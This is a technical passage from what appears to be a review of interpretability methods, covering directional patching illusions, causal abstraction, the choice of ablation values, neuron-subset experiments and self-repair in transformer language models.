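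Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last layer. For the broad part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, which suggests that the missing labels accounted for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered to only 74%. They conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weak because they had removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

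The result for phrase boundaries also has limits. In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% with no information removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use this information slightly when the task is harder. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it tests only what happens after the final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

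Conversely, a neuron with the same value on every input carries no information, but the model's output may still depend on it.

### Patching along a direction

Patching avoids the main weakness of probing because it measures an effect on the output. If patching a head's whole activation changes the answer, later components must respond to the difference. But many researchers want to know which direction within an activation represents a property, so they patch only that direction. This can produce an effect through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

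Let h be the activation on the input being changed, h′ the activation on the other input, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The activation's value along v now matches that of the other input, and everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong using a network with three hidden units. The network copies its input x to the first and third units and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

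x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but never varies. Only the third carries the signal that the network uses. The table shows the effect of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Patched direction | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
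| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units combined equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The combined direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The value along v is 5/√2 for one input and 1/√2 for the other, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units. The change in the second unit raises the output by 4, to 5. Changing the signal in the third unit would have given the same output, but the patch does not change that unit.

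The same calculation works in larger networks. Suppose that a is a direction that varies with a property but has no effect on the output, and b is a direction at right angles to it that can affect the output but doesn't vary with the property. If two inputs differ by d along a, they differ by d/√2 along the combined direction v = (a + b)/√2. Patching along v therefore adds

(d/√2) v = (d/2) a + (d/2) b

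The a part has no effect, but the b part changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected and b dormant. Patching along either one alone does nothing, because a doesn't affect later components and the two inputs don't differ along b.

MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later.

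### The illusion in a real model

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers, which use this signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little.

The researchers searched for a direction in this block using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has a chosen effect. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and trained the direction to make the model prefer the wrong name. They then tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. They also ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

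| Patched activation | Reduction in margin | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP block: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
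| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP block, patching one direction removed almost half the margin, but patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the search does not depend on anything the block has learned.

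The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the name movers don't use it to decide where to attend. They also calculated which direction most affects which of the two names the name movers attend to. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the name movers use the information in the direction DAS found.

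### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are real facts about distributed representations and should not be called illusions. They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a direction the network uses.

Their example is the third unit of the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second of these vectors gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit appears to fail the test even though it carries the signal. This result depends on the vector's length. If the vector is rescaled to a length of 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again, but the misleading combination of the first two units then also gives 5. Without rescaling,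 that combination gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third unit's 1.8. The test therefore fails to identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial in the small network, because one can choose new axes for its hidden units so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. The case for an illusion therefore rests on the experiments with GPT-2, where such a change would have to mix the activations of the MLP block with those of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

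Wu and colleagues consider those experiments weak as well. They regard a patch that changes 4% of the answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets more than 90% of the answers right and their own searches on another task changed about 85% as predicted. They point out that a patch can halve a margin without changing the model's behaviour, for example by reducing the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's average margin in this experiment was about 3.5, and reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. That is a large effect for one direction in one component. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same signal, so none of them needs to change the answer alone.

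The objection is stronger for their experiment on factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions in MLP blocks that made the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block had a negligible effect. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this kind of training may find a direction that only produces one particular answer. We would then learn little from it about how the model recalls facts in general.

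The results could also mean that the MLP block contains two signals about name position that normally cancel out, and that patching along one direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues note that this interpretation is mathematically equivalent to their description. They consider it unlikely because their results suggest that similar directions exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Every such block would then have to contain a pair of signals that cancel out.

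Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals something the network can do, but a localisation claim is about what the model normally does. Swapping the block's whole activation between the two sentences does not move the model towards the wrong name, so the block doesn't normally pass on the signal that the patch appears to change. The two sides also moved closer after the reply. Atticus Geiger, one of the reply's authors, is a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

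### Comparing a network with an algorithm

DAS belongs to a broader approach that tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers match each intermediate step of the algorithm with part of the network, then check whether changing the step has the same effect as changing that part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) develops the theory of this approach.

Suppose a network receives four items and has to decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. A natural algorithm compares the items in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. For A A B B, both pairs are equal, so the answer is yes. For C D E E, the first pair is not equal. If we run the algorithm on A A B B but replace the result for the first pair with the one from C D E E, the answer becomes no.

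A researcher performs the same interchange intervention on the network by running the network on both inputs and copying over only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the result for the first pair. The network should then also answer no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This is stricter than checking whether a patch has any effect, because the algorithm determines the expected answer in advance.

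Wu and colleagues used this measure to trace the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small. At the last token, patching one direction in the residual stream before layer 8 gave the predicted answer 11% of the time, and patching one after the layer gave it about 70% of the time. The rate was 48% for a direction in layer 8's attention output and 0% for one in its MLP output. This supports the earlier finding that attention in layer 8 adds most of the signal.

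The results for individual heads were less clear. Leaving out 8.6 or 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in layer 8, reduced the accuracy most. But no head in the layer could produce the predicted answer alone, and these two together reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. The accuracy measure can exaggerate how spread out it is, because a head that lowers the margin without changing the answer scores zero. Still, the two heads that seem to matter most are not sufficient to switch the answer.

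### When the matching becomes too flexible

To perform an interchange intervention, a researcher needs to specify which part of the activation corresponds to each step of the algorithm. The rule for this, called an alignment map, converts the activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and then converts the result back. The simplest map uses the neurons as they are. DAS usually uses a linear map, which can rotate the axes so that one coordinate combines many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly.

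Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the method becomes meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that satisfies these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
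- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because the activation identifies the input, so a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and return an activation that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Because the theorem applies to any algorithm that solves the task, researchers also can't tell from a perfect alignment which of several algorithms the network follows.

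The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that a researcher could find one from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new examples. They first used a small network that had learned to solve the equality task. With linear maps, the algorithm's intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network computed them. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of location. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

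They then tried the IOI task with Pythia, a family of language models saved at different stages of training. The algorithm's one intermediate step recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complex maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, the alignment was better before training than after. The score therefore can't be measuring a mechanism that the models learned.

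On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, even complex ones. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the item, but that the nonlinear map was too small to use it.

Researchers faced the same problem with probes, where a complex classifier may learn the property itself instead of finding what the model uses. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but a linear map may miss information the model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

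Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful check. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only after full training, and their accuracy rose along with the model's ability to do the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. The linear result is therefore much better evidence about what the model learned.

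But testing an untrained copy of the model wouldn't reveal the problem that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, where a linear search succeeded in an MLP block with random weights. The rest of the model was still trained, so it could supply the block with activations that varied with name position and respond to the block's output. To detect this problem, a researcher has to randomise only the component in question, or patch its whole activation and see whether the effect remains.

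## Testing necessity by removal: what to put in the component's place

A researcher can test whether a component is necessary for a function by removing it and seeing what changes. Later components still take their input from the residual stream, so the researcher has to choose what to add to the stream in the missing component's place. Adding nothing is one of the choices, and it amounts to setting the component's output to zero. The same neurons can look important with one replacement value and irrelevant with another.

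### What each method writes

Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on sentences with a plural subject and 9 on sentences with a singular one, and both kinds are equally common. The table shows five ways to ablate this neuron on a plural sentence.

| Method | Value written | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | What happens if the component is switched off completely? |
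| Mean ablation | The component's average over a reference set of inputs | 10 | What happens if the component stops varying with the input? |
| Resampling | Its value on another input, drawn at random | 9 or 11 | What happens if its value has nothing to do with this input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information or changes it | 9 | How much depends on this particular difference between inputs? |
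| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage on the task | Found by training | How well could the model do with no information from this component? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. On a plural sentence, this neuron's activation of 11 is its average of 10 plus a deviation of 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later components need a steady signal of about 10 but respond the same way to 9 and 11, zero ablation does damage and mean ablation does none. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, and takes a large effect only as evidence that the model can't do entirely without the heads.

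None of these values is neutral. Li and Subramani, who use zeros in their main experiments, point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. The neuron in the example is never near 0, so training has not shaped how later components respond to that value. The mean, 10, is closer to the neuron's normal range, but the neuron never takes that value either. Resampling inserts a value that the neuron does take, but that value may conflict with the rest of the sentence. Later components could then receive a singular signal from this neuron and a plural signal from others, a combination that may never occur in normal use. In this example, resampling also inserts the correct value half the time, so the neuron looks less important on average than it would if the replacement always came from a matched singular sentence.

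### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. It deletes information that later components need, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A spoofed value can make the model treat one input as another. It can also conflict with the values from other components and push the later layers into abnormal states. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component's information.

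To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. They replace its activation with a single constant for all inputs, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated and the intact model's predictions

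Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean. If the model's output changed in proportion to the activation and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the best constant usually differs from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*, the best constant. Resampling writes a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from writing each possible value as a constant, and that average can't be lower than the loss from a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't do less damage either. All these methods delete everything the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

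The tests were run on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Counterfactual ablation was the standard of comparison because the values it inserts come from a matched sentence with almost all the same words, so they rarely clash with the rest of the input.

| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
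|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation therefore did about nine times as much damage as was needed to delete the component's information, and mean ablation did about three times as much. Zero ablation's ranking of components also differed most from the counterfactual ranking. This is a serious problem for a researcher who replaces a head's output with zeros, sees the task fail and concludes that the head supplied information for the task.

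Counterfactual ablation requires someone to design matched inputs for every task, which may be impossible for broad behaviours. The replacement may also still carry useful information because it comes from an input similar to the original. Optimal ablation avoids both problems but needs new training for each set of components removed. Li and Janson concede that this makes it impractical for search methods such as ACDC, which test thousands of removals. Optimal ablation may also leave some spoofing in place if every possible value of a component conveys some information to later layers.

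### How much the choice matters

Two papers from 2024 showed that these choices affect published results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda found that conclusions from patching depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and which output measure she uses. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that the results of testing whole circuits also depend on the type of ablation.

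Replacing a component's output with zeros sometimes has nearly the same effect as replacing it with its average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages. For arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6% and left arithmetic almost unchanged. Averages preserve any signal that stays constant across inputs, so these heads must affect the answers mainly through what varies between inputs.

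The choice of replacement value matters more when a researcher tests sufficiency by replacing everything outside a circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points on a test that removed the components behind a prediction. When the test instead kept a circuit and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. The paper attributes the higher figure to the removal of contributions that oppose the prediction. Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting, as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit, so zeroing everything outside the circuit can raise that logit above its value in the intact model.

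*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a paper on adapting models to languages with little training data, reports a similar problem. One comparison set of heads in a Llama model preserved accuracy well when all other heads were set to zero, even though removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. A good score from keeping only the selected heads can therefore mean that the other heads were interfering with the task.

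Even an empty circuit's score depends on what replaces the removed components. Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka Attribution, found that the score was about 50% with zeros and 0% with activations from a second input. With zeros, the model has no information about either input and is right half the time by chance. When all the activations come from the second input, the model gives that input's answer every time. They also found that some gradient methods that did well with swapped activations did much worse with zeros, so a ranking of attribution methods applies only to the type of ablation used to produce it.

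### The Lion King neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. He estimated from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that nearly 90% of neuron poles have one main function (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, 2026). A pole is one side of a neuron, since positive and negative activations can have different meanings. Neel Nanda objected that the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but can rarely be sure they understand all of it (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 2026).

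In one of the essay's examples, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Cammarata used an attribution graph to find a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, and when he removed them the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without this group, compared with 0.91 when he removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

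This example prompted Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, to ask how much such a result establishes. The essay doesn't state how Cammarata chose the size of the group, what value he wrote in place of the neurons, or what happens when only some of them are removed. Qwen3-32B was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so instead of testing the 18 neurons he ran two studies on smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

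### Neurons that matter but don't carry the answer

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin of the correct letter over the other. For each question, he chose 12 neurons from two layers based on how much setting them to zero lowered the margin, or on a gradient estimate of that drop. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

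Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing any subset of the 12 was close to the sum of its members' separate effects. Subsets that had large effects on the original wording also had large effects on rephrasings, and zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Many researchers would take these results as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

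Yavuz then replaced the same 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, their values from questions with the other correct letter, or their average over other questions. The margin hardly changed in any of these cases, because the neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. Their median magnitude was 2.53, and their median deviation from the average on the other questions was 0.12.

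The size of the change in activation roughly explains the result. Setting a typical neuron in the group to zero changes its activation by 2.53, while setting it to the average changes its activation by 0.12, about a twentieth as much. If the margin falls in proportion, using the average should lower it by about 27% × 0.12 ÷ 2.53, or 1.3%. The model therefore depends on a steady signal from these neurons, but that signal can't identify Paris because it is much the same when the answer is Stockholm.

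The signal also can't be a fixed push towards one letter. That would raise the margin when "A" is correct and lower it when "B" is, but one neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, and still did after Yavuz swapped the options. The neurons may instead change how strongly later layers respond to the answer, whichever letter is correct, though Yavuz did not test this.

The usual checks failed to reveal the problem because a steady signal passes all of them:

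- Random neurons show whether removing any 12 neurons would do similar harm. They don't show whether the selected ones matter because of what they carry or because the model needs them to be on.
- Additivity shows that the neurons' effects don't depend much on one another. Twelve constant signals can add up as neatly as twelve pieces of information about Paris.
- A signal that is present on every question will do the same harm on every question when someone removes it. Transfer is therefore what one should expect from neurons that carry nothing specific to the question.

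The selection method made this outcome more likely. A gradient estimate of the effect of zeroing a neuron is its activation multiplied by the gradient, so a neuron whose activation is always 2.53 can score highly. Attribution patching instead uses the difference between the neuron's activations on two inputs, which would give such a neuron a score close to zero.

For these ten questions, the study shows that the 27% drop doesn't reveal where the model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The neurons might still carry information in other settings, since all the questions had the same form and followed the same kind of worked examples. For example, the neurons' activations might differ between multiple-choice questions and ordinary prose, and replacing them with their average over ordinary prose might do as much damage as setting them to zero.

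### Changing "Scar" to "Simba"

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 riddles that take two steps to solve. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, here Simba, the bridge. He used three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which could answer nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 riddles. He kept the riddles that each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 for the right answer over the bridge.

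In the main experiment, he patched 12 neurons instead of removing them, using their activations from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred the bridge. He chose the neurons separately for each riddle and then tested every subset.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
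| Answer flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer: range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
| Riddles with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last two rows include only riddles for which the full group flipped the answer. On the Lion King riddle, the smallest flipping subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The full group of 12 neurons does turn "Scar" into "Simba", but up to eight of them are unnecessary for the change.

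These neurons carry something specific to their riddle. Patching them lowered the margin by 152% to 189% of its original size in the median riddle, depending on the model. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in a different riddle, using that riddle's own first step, the median drop was only 9% to 18%. Patching also raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 points and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a group selected for that purpose lowered the right answer's logit by 5.4 points but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. On a question about the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, patching made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Leonardo da Vinci" instead of "Italy", while zeroing made it answer "France", which is neither the right answer nor the bridge.

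But only part of the effect comes from information about the bridge. When Yavuz patched the neurons with values from a different two-step riddle, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. So roughly half of the effect occurs without any information about Simba, just because the neurons no longer hold the values that support "Scar". For this reason, Yavuz doesn't claim that the groups represent only the bridge.

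### What disjoint subsets mean

If overwriting either of two subsets with no neuron in common is enough to lose the answer "Scar", the model needs both subsets to keep it. The experiment therefore shows two ways for a researcher to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms for the riddle, either of which would be enough to reach that answer. The later question of whether different circuits can each produce a behaviour requires a test of sufficiency.

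Disjoint subsets may also reflect how close the model was to changing its answer. Suppose that patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and that the effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine of the same neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Across the three models, disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Neuron effects were also roughly additive, though a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. But he chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results from Qwen3-1.7B, and the riddles differ in more than their margins, so the pattern should be tested on new riddles.

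In both studies, Yavuz worked alone and tested at most 11 riddles per model, on models no larger than 1.7 billion parameters. He intervened only at the last token, so he may have missed the step from the film to Simba if it happens earlier in the sentence. He compared each group with only one random group, and selected neurons mainly by their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only together. He also identified the disjoint subsets from the margin without checking what the model would write. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how often published groups contain unnecessary neurons. The first study does show convincingly that a group can pass the usual checks without carrying the answer, since a single example is enough to prove this.

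### Choosing a removal test

The right replacement value depends on the claim. Someone who plans to delete a component from a model should test it with zeros, because deletion also sets its output to zero. Someone who claims that a component recalls a fact or tracks a noun's number should replace its output with the value it takes on a matched input where that fact or number differs. If no such inputs exist, optimal ablation is the best substitute, and mean ablation or resampling is an alternative that takes less compute. In each case the researcher needs to name the reference inputs, since an average over other questions about capitals can differ greatly from an average over ordinary prose.

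Comparing two of these tests is often useful. *Beyond Importance* (2026) does this for factual recall in GPT-2 small. It measures how sensitive the margin is to swapping in a component's activation from another input, then subtracts how sensitive the margin is to removing the component. A positive difference suggests that the component carries content, because the wrong content does more harm than no content. The two groups of components the paper examines most closely had positive differences with both zero and mean ablation. Yavuz's capital-city neurons would have a negative difference, since swapping their activations had no effect and zeroing them lowered the margin by 27%.

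Controls should rule out other explanations for the effect. The researcher should compare the chosen components with many random sets from the same layers, not just one. Replacing the components' values with values from other questions of the same kind tests whether the effect depends on content. If the claim concerns one fact or riddle, the same intervention should have much less effect on others. The researcher should also report the intact model's margin, because a small margin makes almost any group of components look important. A small effect is harder to interpret, since other components may take over part of the lost function.

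If the group passes, the next step is to find out how much of it the effect requires. Testing every subset is feasible for 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, but the 18 in Goodfire's example would have 262,144. For larger groups, one can rank the components by their individual effects and add them one at a time until the answer changes. This works reasonably well when effects are roughly additive, but it finds only one small subset, which may not be the smallest. A subset may not be minimal even if the effect disappears whenever any one component is left out, because a much smaller subset can still flip the answer if some of the components counteract others. Yavuz initially used this check for minimality and had to correct it. Even a minimal subset is minimal only within the starting group, at the chosen threshold and with the chosen replacement value.

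## When other components take over after a removal

If removing a component barely changes a model's output, the component may have contributed nothing to it, or it may have been mainly responsible for it and other components took over after the removal. The size of the change doesn't show which of these happened.

Suppose a model outputs max(a, b), the larger of two components' values, with a = 3 and b = 2. Removing a component sets its value to zero.

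| Removed | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 3 |

In the intact model, a determines the whole output, but removing it costs only 1. Removing b costs nothing. A researcher who removes one component at a time would therefore account for only 1 of the 3 points that the two components supply together. The rest is their interaction, which is the joint cost minus the separate costs:

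interaction = 3 − 1 − 0 = 2

The interaction is also how much b's effect grows when a is removed. Without a, removing b lowers the output from 2 to 0, so b's effect is 2, compared with 0 in the intact model. A component like b, which matters little until another is missing, is called a backup component.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so a backup can produce the same behaviour only if it responds to a. Suppose a writes 3 and a later component writes max(2 − a, 0). The later component writes 0 while a is present and 2 once a is removed, so the sum is 3 with a and 2 without it, as before.

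The direct effect of removing a is the change in the output when every other component keeps its intact activation. In this example it is a loss of 3, because the later component keeps writing 0. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond, which is a loss of 1. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Self-repair is the gap between the two:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect = 3 − 1 = 2

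A gap of 2 can also arise without a backup. Suppose the later component instead writes −2/3 of whatever a writes. The output is then 3 − 2 = 1 with a and 0 without it. The direct effect is again 3, the total effect 1 and the self-repair 2, but no component has taken over for a, because the later one has only stopped subtracting. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues call this subtraction erasure in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). The difference matters for a claim that a is necessary, because removing a leaves two thirds of the output if there is a backup and none if there is erasure.

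### Early measurements

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed its backup name movers because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they removed one attention layer or MLP block at a time, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of the removal was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a removal can also disrupt later layers.

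They found two reasons for this. First, in one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Second, late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks lowering the logit less, so even very regular self-repair need not involve a backup.

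The result rules out dropout as a general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they didn't test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tested every head on a million tokens of its training data. They also tested other model families, including GPT-2 and Llama. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly made up for the removal. This self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Removing a head that supported the right answer sometimes improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

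One of the mechanisms they found involves no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length (this step is called LayerNorm). A head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

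change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half of the head's contribution, even though every other component writes the same output as before.

Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they looked at the tokens where the head contributed most. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they used values from other text, on 99% with averages and on all of them with zeros. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a side effect of the ablation.

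Rescaling adds less when the output measure is a margin instead of a logit, because a margin is usually much smaller. With a margin of 3, the first term in the example would be 0.06 instead of 0.30.

They traced the other mechanism to individual neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

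Rushing and Nanda suggest that models repair themselves because each layer adds what is still missing from the answer in the residual stream. A backup name mover would then do little in the intact model because an earlier head has already written the name. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names too. But models didn't seem to repair the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

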